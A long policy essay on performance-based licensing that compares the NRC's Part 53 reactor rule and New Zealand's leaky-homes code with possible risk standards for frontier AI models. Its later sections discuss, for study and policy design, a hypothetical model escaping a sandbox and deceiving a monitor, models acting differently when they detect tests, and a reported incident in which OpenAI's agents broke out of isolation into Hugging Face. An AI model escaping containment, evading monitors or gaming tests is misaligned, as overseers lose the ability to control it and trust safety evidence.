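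Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* compares the older rules to a law that requires every vehicle to have four wheels, which excludes motorcycles. A performance-based law would instead require that a vehicle be able to steer and brake. The comparison shows the burden on developers, but rules that don't fit a design can also leave the public exposed, because a rule written for water-cooled plants may not cover a hazard found only in molten-salt plants.

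### Seven years from the Act to the rule

NRC had known about the problem for decades. According to NRC's *Part 53*, the agency told Congress in 2012 that the prescriptive parts of its rules "clearly focus on the current fleet". The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which became law on 14 January 2019, required NRC to write a technology-inclusive alternative.

NRC staff discussed drafts at public meetings from 2020 and published a proposed rule on 30 October 2024, which drew 915 separate comments. The final version, NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April. It came more than seven years after the Act, which became law a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Congress had allowed until the end of 2027, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part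 53 final rule* (2026).

Part 53 is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Parts 50 and 52 remain available. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half.

### Safety criteria and safety functions

Suppose that a company wants to build a small molten-salt reactor under Part 53. All the figures for this plant are invented.

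The company starts with the results it must achieve. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, the text of Part 53, sets a numerical limit for "design-basis accidents", the accidents a plant's main safety equipment must handle. A person at the edge of the land the company controls must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours after a release begins. At the outer edge of a thinly populated zone beyond it, the same limit applies to the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, so 25 rem is roughly 40 years' worth.

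According to a footnote, 25 rem is a reference value for judging designs, not an acceptable dose for the public. Some commenters thought it was far too high. One pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuating people at a projected 1 to 5 rem, and suggested 10 rem as the upper reference level. In its replies, NRC (2026) kept the figure for consistency with its other regulations and argued that safety did not depend on this one criterion.

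Part 53 sets no dose limit for any other accident. The company must instead propose "comprehensive risk metrics", which measure the plant's overall risk, and show that the plant meets objectives the NRC finds acceptable.

Next the company works out which safety functions will keep the plant within these criteria. Part 53 sets one primary function for every reactor, which is to limit the release of radioactive material. The company has to identify the others for its own design. They might include controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and preventing harmful chemical reactions. Light-water and molten-salt plants would both need to remove heat, but a molten-salt plant would also have to keep its salt from freezing in the pipes.

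### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates what could go wrong in a plant, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. An analyst starts with an initiating event and asks whether each safeguard would then work. The possible answers form the branches of an event tree.

In the hypothetical plant, the main cooling pump stops about once every ten years. A passive system that moves heat by natural air circulation should then take over, but it fails one time in 1,000. If it fails, an outer barrier still holds back most of the radioactive material 95% of the time.

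| Passive cooling | Outer barrier | Frequency per year | Dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 | None |
| Fails | Holds | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 rem |
| Fails | Leaks | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 rem |

The worst sequence is expected to happen about once in 200,000 years. A real assessment covers a great many sequences, including fires, earthquakes and mistakes by staff.

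The 5% chance of a leak must be the chance given that passive cooling has failed. If an earthquake could break both the cooling system and the barrier, the two failures would not be independent, and an analyst who tested the barrier alone would underestimate the risk, perhaps badly.

The company also needs evidence for its probabilities. To be 95% confident that the passive system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Designers of a new reactor rarely have that much data, so they rely on component tests, computer models and expert judgement. One commenter told the NRC that very low frequencies cannot be verified. Attempts to quantify AI risk face a similar shortage of data.

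Under Parts 50 and 52, PRA mostly supplements other requirements, whereas Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* calls it central to Part 53. In comments on the proposed rule, Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) asked NRC to require a "risk evaluation" that could use a wider range of methods. The final text, in eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, no longer requires a PRA; it also accepts another systematic risk evaluation or a combination of the two.

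### The frequency-consequence target

In August 2019, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, published guidance (NEI 18-04) that includes a method for judging the frequency and dose of each sequence together. NRC endorsed the method for reactors that do not use light water and drew on it for Part 53.

NEI 18-04 plots each sequence's frequency against the dose at the site boundary over 30 days, using logarithmic axes. A target line on the chart allows larger doses for rarer events.

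| Frequency per plant per year | Target dose |
|---|---|
| From 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 rem |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem |
| 1 in 2 million | 750 rem |

Straight lines connect these points. The dose at the last point would kill most people who received no medical treatment, so the target allows a lethal dose if the accident is rare enough.

The worst sequence in the invented plant has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which lies between the last two rows. On the line connecting them, the target dose is

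25 × (10⁻⁴ ÷ 5 × 10⁻⁶)^0.642 ≈ 171 rem

The exponent is the slope of the line. The sequence would cause a dose of 100 rem, so it is inside the target.

If passive cooling really fails one time in 100, the sequence becomes ten times as frequent, the target drops to about 39 rem, and the same 100 rem is well above it. Only the estimated failure rate has changed, and nobody could easily check that estimate by experiment. NEI 18-04 does not treat the target as a strict boundary between safe and unsafe plants, which is sensible given how uncertain the inputs can be.

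A plant could have hundreds of possible accident sequences that each fall just inside the target but together pose too much risk. NEI 18-04 therefore also limits the total risk from all sequences.

### Choosing the accidents and grading the equipment

Under Part 53, the company uses its risk evaluation to choose which events to analyse, instead of working from a list of accidents in the rule. These events range from those expected during the plant's life to very unlikely ones. The rule defines "unlikely" events as "infrequent rather than rare" and "very unlikely" ones as "rare", without giving numerical frequencies. The NRC lets applicants propose the boundaries between categories.

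The company must select at least one design-basis accident that could cause a dose above 25 rem if nothing stopped it, and analyse it more strictly. This analysis must use cautious assumptions throughout and count only on "safety-related" equipment and any human actions the rules allow. The company cannot excuse a failure at this stage by showing that the accident is unlikely.

Applicants have some freedom in choosing which equipment to classify as safety-related. Suppose the company chooses the passive cooling system. The analysis can then assume that this system takes over when the pump stops, and nobody at the boundary receives a dose. If the company chooses the outer barrier instead, the analysis must assume that cooling fails but the barrier holds, which gives a dose of 2 rem. Either choice meets the 25 rem criterion. The choice affects costs because safety-related equipment must meet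 the NRC's full quality-assurance requirements.

Part 53 puts equipment that is not safety-related but still matters to overall risk in a middle category, with extra requirements that depend on its role. Equipment in neither category can be ordinary commercial equipment. This grading is part of what makes the rule risk-informed.

The company could not build an excellent cooling system and leave out the barrier. Part 53 requires "defence in depth", or several independent layers of protection. For accidents other than design-basis ones, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on any single feature, "no matter how robust". The Breakthrough Institute objects that this can add layers to inherently safe designs without changing the risk much. But the layers also protect against errors in the risk estimates. If passive cooling failed ten times as often as expected, the barrier would still stop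 95% of the large releases.

The NRC left some traditional requirements out of Part 53. One is Part 50's single failure criterion, which concerns the loss of any one component's safety function without explicitly considering how much that component matters. The NRC dropped this criterion because it expects risk evaluation, defence in depth and monitoring to serve the same purpose. It also dropped the assessment of a large aircraft hitting the plant, because it judged that the wider analysis of hazards and security threats covers this sufficiently.

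Part 53 prescribes some physical measures as well as outcomes. Every plant must be able to stop the chain reaction and cool its fuel for a long time, and must use fire-resistant materials wherever practical. Safety-related features must follow accepted engineering codes where these apply. Most reactor designs can meet these requirements.

### Duties after the licence

After receiving the licence, the company must update its risk analysis at least every five years until the plant closes permanently, taking account of changes to equipment, procedures and performance data. If experience showed that passive cooling was less reliable than the company had claimed, the next update should reflect it. The company must also notify NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety.

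Small changes to a plant do not always need NRC's approval, and the proposed rule set a numerical threshold for those that do. A commenter, who described the threshold as a 25% change in margins, warned that designers might avoid claiming large safety margins so that later changes would not trigger a review. NRC agreed that a specific number could cause problems, revised the criterion and left the matter to guidance, which it can change more easily.

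### Health objectives without numbers

NRC's 1986 policy on safety goals includes two numerical health objectives. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The usual calculation takes the ordinary accident risk as about 5 in 10,000 a year and the cancer risk as about 2 in 1,000:

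- prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year
- death from cancer: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

NRC staff planned to use these objectives in Part 53, and early drafts included them, but the final rule does not. Its section on risk (eCFR, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*) contains no numbers and requires only that the plant satisfy "risk performance objectives" that are acceptable to NRC and "provide an appropriate level of safety".

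The old objectives still matter in practice. The Breakthrough Institute notes that the final rule refers to them, and expects most applicants to adopt established benchmarks rather than risk rejection by inventing their own. The NRC has also described some acceptable metrics in the notice accompanying the rule and promised more guidance. A developer may therefore have to meet much the same numbers as before, but can no longer rely on the regulation to state them.

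The NRC defends the omission by arguing that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance accepts that an overall risk metric cannot prove adequate protection by itself, but supports having one as part of the case.

### Flexibility against certainty

Developers and their supporters criticised the drafts for being both too rigid and too vague. One commenter wanted to replace the 25 rem criterion with a general duty to set performance outcomes suited to each technology. NRC refused because such high-level criteria would make licensing more uncertain. Another commenter wanted to delete the section on overall risk because it was open-ended and left too much to NRC staff, but NRC kept it.

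The Breakthrough Institute welcomes the final rule but thinks it still lacks a clear definition of "safe enough". Applicants may choose their own method of evaluating risk without knowing exactly how NRC will judge it. They also cannot directly cite NRC approvals under Parts 50 and 52, even for a comparable design, though they can reuse the technical information. The institute expects Part 53 to suit developers with unusual designs who are early in the process, and to appeal less to those who value precedent.

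These complaints are hard to resolve together. A fixed risk limit would make decisions more predictable but bring back some of the rigidity that developers disliked. Koops identified the same trade-off between lasting rules and legal certainty in communications law.

Part 53 has no record of results yet. Even if a developer had applied on the day the rule took effect, an 18-month review would run until October 2027. Congress has offered an award to cover the licensing costs of the first successful applicant, which should encourage developers to apply. The NRC has also proposed modernising Parts 50 and 52, which could make Part 53 less distinct from them.

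### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand has a longer record, and a much worse one. Under its Building Act 1991, builders needed consent before starting work, so the system was a form of licensing. On 1 January 1993, a performance-based code replaced detailed building standards. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to help the economy by making construction more innovative and efficient.

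#### What the code left open

The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage. It did not specify what walls should be made of, how far roofs should overhang them or whether walls needed a drainage gap behind the outer surface. A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", an official example that automatically satisfied the code, or propose an "alternative solution" and persuade the authorities that it would work.

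The official examples covered little. According to an article in Building Today, the one for exterior walls only nominally covered three types of cladding and did not effectively cover windows. It relied on architects to use their own skill for anything more complicated.

Many new houses had smooth, sealed cladding and little or no roof overhang. Once water got in through a crack, it could not easily get out. Builders had also begun to use untreated timber frames, which rotted faster.

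#### Who checked

The Building Industry Authority, a national body, was responsible for the code, and local authorities enforced it, as the minister Lianne Dalziel explained in *Lianne Dalziel address to master builders*. Each local authority had to judge unfamiliar walls from drawings and site visits. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* finds that the feedback between local practice and the wider system was weak. A local authority could therefore keep approving a type of wall that was already failing in another town.

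The system's designers also expected too much from insurance and the courts. The same analysis distinguishes risks that people can assess from uncertainty about how a new regulatory system will work. Insurers can price a risk if they have data on past losses, but they have none for a new kind of wall, and owners may not notice rot for years.

#### What it cost

PricewaterhouseCoopers put the financial liability for New Zealand's leaky homes at NZ$11.3 billion, cited by Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) in *Weathertight buildings*. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* treats this as the lowest current estimate, equal to about 6% of the country's annual GDP. The highest estimate was NZ$33 billion, which assumes 110,000 homes costing an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace. Neither figure includes the effects on people's health. Building reports that 89,000 leaky homes were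 built between 1992 and 2002, a quarter of all new homes.

#### Whether the code was to blame

The government asked Don Hunn, a former head of the civil service, to investigate. In the excerpts of his report published by Laxon, Hunn called the 1991 Act a product of the laissez-faire thinking of its time and recommended reassessing it. He also found that New Zealanders knew more about the pitfalls of buying a used car than about those of buying a new home, according to Scoop's *Building Review Discussion Paper released*.

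*Building Today* defends the code by saying that "not one leaky building complied" with it. This is nearly true by definition, since the code prohibited damaging leaks. The councils had the difficult task of deciding before construction whether a wall would leak many years later. A standard can require the right result and still fail if nobody can tell in time whether a builder will achieve it.

The performance-based code was probably not the only cause of New Zealand's leaking houses. House design and timber treatment changed at about the same time, and a detailed code could have approved bad walls too. British Columbia had its own wave of leaking apartment blocks in the 1980s and 1990s, before Canada adopted an objective-based code. In a 2003 analysis of the New Zealand case, the political scientist Peter May put more emphasis on weak accountability than on the idea of regulating by results.

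New Zealand's legislators seem to have agreed, and in 2004 they replaced the system with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as still performance-based but more conservative. Dalziel's proposals included a more precise code, more official examples, product certification, better-qualified builders and inspectors, and a more active regulator. Later guidance on walls scores a design on factors such as wind exposure and roof overhang, and requires a drained gap behind many types of cladding. Builders can still propose alternatives, but those who follow the official examples get much more detailed instructions.

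### Conditions for performance-based rules

*Performance-Based Regulation*, a 2003 study by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, explains when rules based on results are likely to work. Their main attraction is that companies can find cheaper methods and adopt new technology without waiting for the regulator. But the regulator must be able to state the result clearly and measure whether a company has achieved it. The rules work less well if they depend on inaccurate predictions instead of measured events. Small companies may prefer explicit instructions, because working out their own method can cost more than following a standard one.

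The table applies these conditions to the two cases. The last row comes from New Zealand's experience.

| Condition | Reactors under Part 53 | New Zealand homes after 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| The required result is clear | A number for design-basis accidents, but none for overall risk | A general duty to keep out damaging water |
| The regulator can measure it | Mostly by prediction, because severe accidents are rare | Often only after several years |
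| Companies can find their own methods | Specialist developers with engineering staff | Many small builders |
| Checkers are expert and learn from failures | One national regulator, with updated risk analyses | Many local authorities, with weak feedback |

Reactors do better on the last two conditions, but both systems depend heavily on prediction. A builder's mistake becomes visible when the wall rots, whereas a reactor could run for its whole life without anyone discovering that its owner had underestimated the risk of a one-in-200,000-year accident. This is a strong reason to keep defence in depth, even if doing so makes Part 53 less technology-neutral than its critics would like.

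In a later article, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating this approach as a panacea. He wants regulators to compare it with the alternatives as they would be enforced in practice, but does not recommend abandoning it. By that test, a detailed wall standard may keep out more water than a better-worded performance duty if an ordinary council inspector can check only the standard.

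## Setting a risk standard for AI models

A performance-based licence would require the developer of a frontier model to show that the model is safe enough, so someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. A law could set an absolute ceiling on risk, require the benefits to outweigh the risks, or require the developer to write a safety plan and follow it. Most current AI rules take the last approach. The FRONTIER Act would add a test weighing benefits against risks for the largest developers.

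### Ceilings, balances and plans

Regulators in other industries often cap risk at a set level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where the chance of a failure that stops an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means comparing the cost of each precaution with the safety it would add.

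A balance can give very different results from a ceiling. Suppose that a coding assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping criminals cause $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage:

0.0001 × $1,000,000,000 = $100,000 a year

A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss amounts to an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and almost any commercial model is worth more than that. An assistant worth $200 million a year to its users would pass a balance test even if the yearly chance of such a loss were almost one in five. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would forbid the assistant at that level of risk, however useful it was.

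The table applies all three standards to hypothetical models. Each death counts as a loss of $14 million, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

| Model | Yearly risk | Yearly benefit | Ceiling of 1 in 100,000 | Benefits outweigh risks | Developer follows its plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 billion in damage | $200 million | Fails | Passes | Passes |
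| Biology model | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 100 million deaths | $200 million | Passes | Fails, with an expected loss of $1.4 billion | Passes |
| Translation model | None | $5 million | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the developer skipped a test it had promised |

The biology model shows that a balance can be stricter than a ceiling when the possible harm is enormous. A better ceiling would set a lower maximum probability for worse outcomes, as the reactor guidance in NEI 18-04 does. Koessler and colleagues find that limits pairing likelihood with severity are much more common than a single limit.

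Supporters of balancing risks against benefits can point out that a risk ceiling might block a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused. Drug regulators use a balance for this reason. But a patient who takes a risky drug usually also gets the benefit, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. A balance therefore lets a developer offset harm to strangers with benefits to its customers.

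Nuclear ceilings would also need adjusting before they could be applied to AI. The British limits concern the risk to one person, and only people near a plant face much risk from it. An AI model that imposed a 1 in a million yearly risk of death on each of 340 million Americans would cause 340 expected deaths a year. A ceiling for AI should therefore apply to total harm. It should also account for the number of models. If 200 models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year.

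### The FRONTIER Act's balance

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Assessors would have to consider the probability and size of both. The definition is technology-neutral and sets no numerical threshold.

The bill counts benefits of every size, but only some harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of the listed ways, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If a model helped thieves steal $10 million from each of 1,000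 companies in separate attacks, the $10 billion loss might not count against the model at all, while all the benefits to honest customers would count in its favour.

The definition also leaves unclear what a model's benefits should be measured against. Suppose a new model is worth $200 million a year to its users, but they could switch to a safer rival and lose only $5 million of that value. The benefit is $200 million compared with having no AI and $5 million compared with using the rival. The second figure seems more relevant, because society gives up only $5 million by refusing the model. An assessor could use either figure under the bill's definition, although the Commerce Department could settle the question when it writes minimum requirements for assessments.

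Another difficulty is that risks are harder to estimate than benefits. A developer can support a forecast of benefits with sales and customer surveys, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes on which to base a forecast of risks. The developer also has a reason to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks.

Private assessors, whom the largest developers must hire, would apply the balance. They would report whether a developer had reached an acceptable level and recommend changes. The civil penalties in the same part of the bill cover misleading statements and procedural breaches, such as refusing access or failing to submit a report, but not failing the balance itself. For these developers, the definition would serve more as a standard for assessors than as a condition of permission to operate.

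The bill also contains versions of the other two kinds of standard. Large developers would have to write and follow their own safety frameworks. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" without having to weigh its benefits first. This resembles an absolute ceiling, except that nobody has said how large a "material" risk must be.

### Estimating the risk

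Ceilings and balances both depend on estimates. Researchers have made the most progress on estimates for cyberattacks, for which some records of past losses exist.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The figures below are invented and concern ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

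| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $270 million |

AI adds $170 million a year in this example, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each answer, discussed their reasoning with each other and then revised their estimates.

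Each attack scenario required 50 estimates per person, so the human experts covered only ransomware against small businesses. For all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human reviewed its answers. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values from the estimated ranges many times to get a distribution of total losses. This shows how uncertainty about each factor affects the total.

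The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Murray and colleagues suspect that the fall was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out some of the extreme losses.

The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of AI's effect on total risk could differ more than tenfold. The humans also disagreed with each other, and one gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure.

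Such differences could decide whether a developer got a licence. Suppose the law allowed a model to add up to $1 billion of damage a year. In the ransomware example, an expert who estimated $170 million would approve the model, while one who estimated ten times as much would refuse it. A developer that could choose its expert would presumably choose the one with the lower estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also lacked much of the data they wanted, because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often conceal attacks.

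*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, relied on even fewer people. Researchers invited twenty experts to estimate how much AI would help criminals create and use malicious software, and seven answered every question. The results suggested that the models of the time might raise the chance of success by 5–10%.

#### From dollars to a test

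*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to cybercrime worldwide. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It considers how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if its developer made it available to the public, to selected customers or only to its own staff.

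The researchers' central estimate is that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. If the added harm scales with the starting estimate, the range would be about $13 billion to $133 billion. The researchers assumed most of the other inputs themselves and call the percentages illustrative.

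They took the $1 billion benchmark from laws such as California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Their figure adds up the damage from many separate attacks over a year, so a model could exceed $1 billion by their measure without posing much risk of a billion-dollar incident. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

Under the proposed test for models, extra safeguards would apply once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using a fixed amount of computing. The test does not need a dollar figure. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

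Anterola and colleagues would trigger the safeguards only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate was above zero, so that one lucky success wouldn't be enough. But with the interval they specify, one success in ten attempts is enough. The test can also miss a capable model, because one that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. Running more attempts would help with this second problem.

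Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which abilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on tests of those abilities when making decisions. Stating the acceptable risk openly makes it harder for a company to change its mind about what is tolerable when it wants to release a model. The approach also avoids fixing particular safety measures too early. But a strict limit could reward companies for producing low risk estimates.

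Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. The spread in newer estimates supports the same conclusion. The title of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the field's technical foundations, suggests that researchers do not consider risk modeling a solved problem.

A regulator that still wanted a ceiling could apply it to the upper end of the range of estimates instead of the average. In the ransomware example, a developer whose experts' estimates ranged from $170 million to $1.7 billion would fail a $1 billion limit until it had better evidence. This would give developers a reason to reduce uncertainty, though they might just choose experts who agree with each other.

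### Building a safety case

A developer can also use a safety case to argue that a model is safe without reducing everything to one number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case concerns a given context. The developer makes a claim, explains why it should be true, gives evidence for each step and states the conditions under which the argument holds.

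Suppose that a company wants to train a model that is good at hacking. Its safety case might look like this, with invented figures.

1. **Claim.** During this training run, the model will not damage any computer outside the company.
2. **Argument.** The model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no connection to the internet. If it finds a way out, a monitoring program will alert staff, who can shut it down before it does any damage.
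3. **Evidence.** Outside testers estimate that the sandbox would fail in one run out of 100. The monitor caught 98 of 100 staged escapes, and staff stopped the model in time in all 98.
4. **Conditions.** The case covers one model and one run. It lapses if the company connects the model to new tools or if the model becomes better at hacking than the systems that tested the sandbox.

If the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing, the monitor has a 2% chance of missing an escape, and the two fail independently, the chance of an undetected escape is 1 in 5,000. But a model capable enough to leave the sandbox may also be better at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half of real escapes, the chance is 1 in 200. A good reviewer would ask whether the staged escapes used to test the monitor resembled what a very capable model would try, and a licensing authority could refuse permission until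 the company had tested this.

This argument depends on control, because the company assumes the model might try to escape. For a weaker model, the developer could argue that it cannot do the harm. A developer might also argue that a capable model would not misbehave even if it could, but this is hard to show if the model can detect when it is being tested.

#### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company admitted that it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical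 safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

The proposal concerns training as well as release, so it would suit a development licence. It came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice.

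By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system. Its own safety group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may review the decisions. A licence would give the final decision to somebody outside the company.

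OpenAI's leaders went further in a later proposal. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal combines a fairly technology-neutral safety standard with a technology-specific trigger, but does not specify who would enforce either.

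### What carries over from nuclear power

Probabilistic risk assessment works for reactors partly because engineers know most of the ways a plant can fail. A language model has no equivalent of a reactor's list of pumps, pipes and valves, because its abilities come from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. An event tree for the Hugging Face attack would have needed a branch in which hundreds of supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and probably nobody would have thought of that beforehand.

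Reactor engineers also have failure records for many standard components. AI developers have one advantage, since they can run a model 3,000 times in an afternoon, while testing a cooling system that often would be very expensive. But 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if the tests resemble real use. The tests may not resemble real use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if criminals use it in ways the testers never considered.

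Criminals look for weaknesses in safeguards, and an AI model might too, whereas a broken pump does not. If a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts to misuse a model, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then repeat the successful method and share it. Nuclear plants face saboteurs too, but regulators deal with them mainly through security rules rather than failure rates.

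Reactors also change slowly enough for a five-yearly risk analysis to remain useful, whereas AI developers change their models and software far more often. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors attach conditions to their findings and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its conditions no longer holds. They also recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's management, along with extra reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring.

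Several nuclear practices still seem useful for AI. When data are scarce, the nuclear industry collects expert estimates in a structured way, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on that experience. Defence in depth also applies to AI, and OpenAI adopted it more widely after the Hugging Face attack showed that a sandbox alone was not enough.

The most useful practice may be the analysis of design-basis accidents, in which a reactor company cannot excuse a failure by calling the accident unlikely. An AI licence could similarly require a developer to assume that the model is trying to escape and that one safeguard has already failed, and then to show that the remaining safeguards prevent serious harm. An inspector could check this without agreeing with the developer about how likely an escape is.

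### Starting with the developer's own plan

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is mostly management-based. Providers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those whose models pose systemic risk must assess the risks, decide which they consider acceptable and describe their approach in a safety framework.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the Code's commitment that providers assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring risk management, and giving assurance that it works. Providers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These requirements are sensible, but a provider could meet all of them while accepting more risk than the public would.

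California, New York and Illinois also rely mainly on developers' own frameworks, so one framework can serve several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with both California's law and the EU Code. It covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

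The plans differ a lot. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of twelve companies' safety policies. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a possible threshold but postponed the details, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. If a law requires only that a company follow its plan, the company can avoid a difficult commitment by removing it from the plan.

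Even so, regulators have good reason to start with management-based rules. Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for them largely apply, because AI companies differ and regulators cannot easily measure the outcome. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, and recommend policies that generate evidence for later rules. A regulator that chose a numerical ceiling today would be relying on estimates that can differ tenfold. An overly strict ceiling could needlessly block useful models, while developers could cite a lax one as official approval of a dangerous model.

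Nuclear regulators also took a long time to quantify acceptable risk. The first commercial US plants opened in the late 1950s, but the NRC did not adopt its numerical health objectives until 1986. By then it had decades of operating experience and the accident at Three Mile Island to learn from.

A licence based on plans could still be demanding. The authority could reject inadequate plans and bar developers from removing a commitment without its approval. It could also require every plan to state the highest risk the developer would accept, an estimate of the actual risk with a range, and the assumptions behind that estimate. After a few years, the authority could compare the estimates with reported incidents and set the same risk limit for all developers where the evidence was good enough. It would probably set a limit for cyberattacks before biological weapons, because cyberattacks are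 common enough to provide data.

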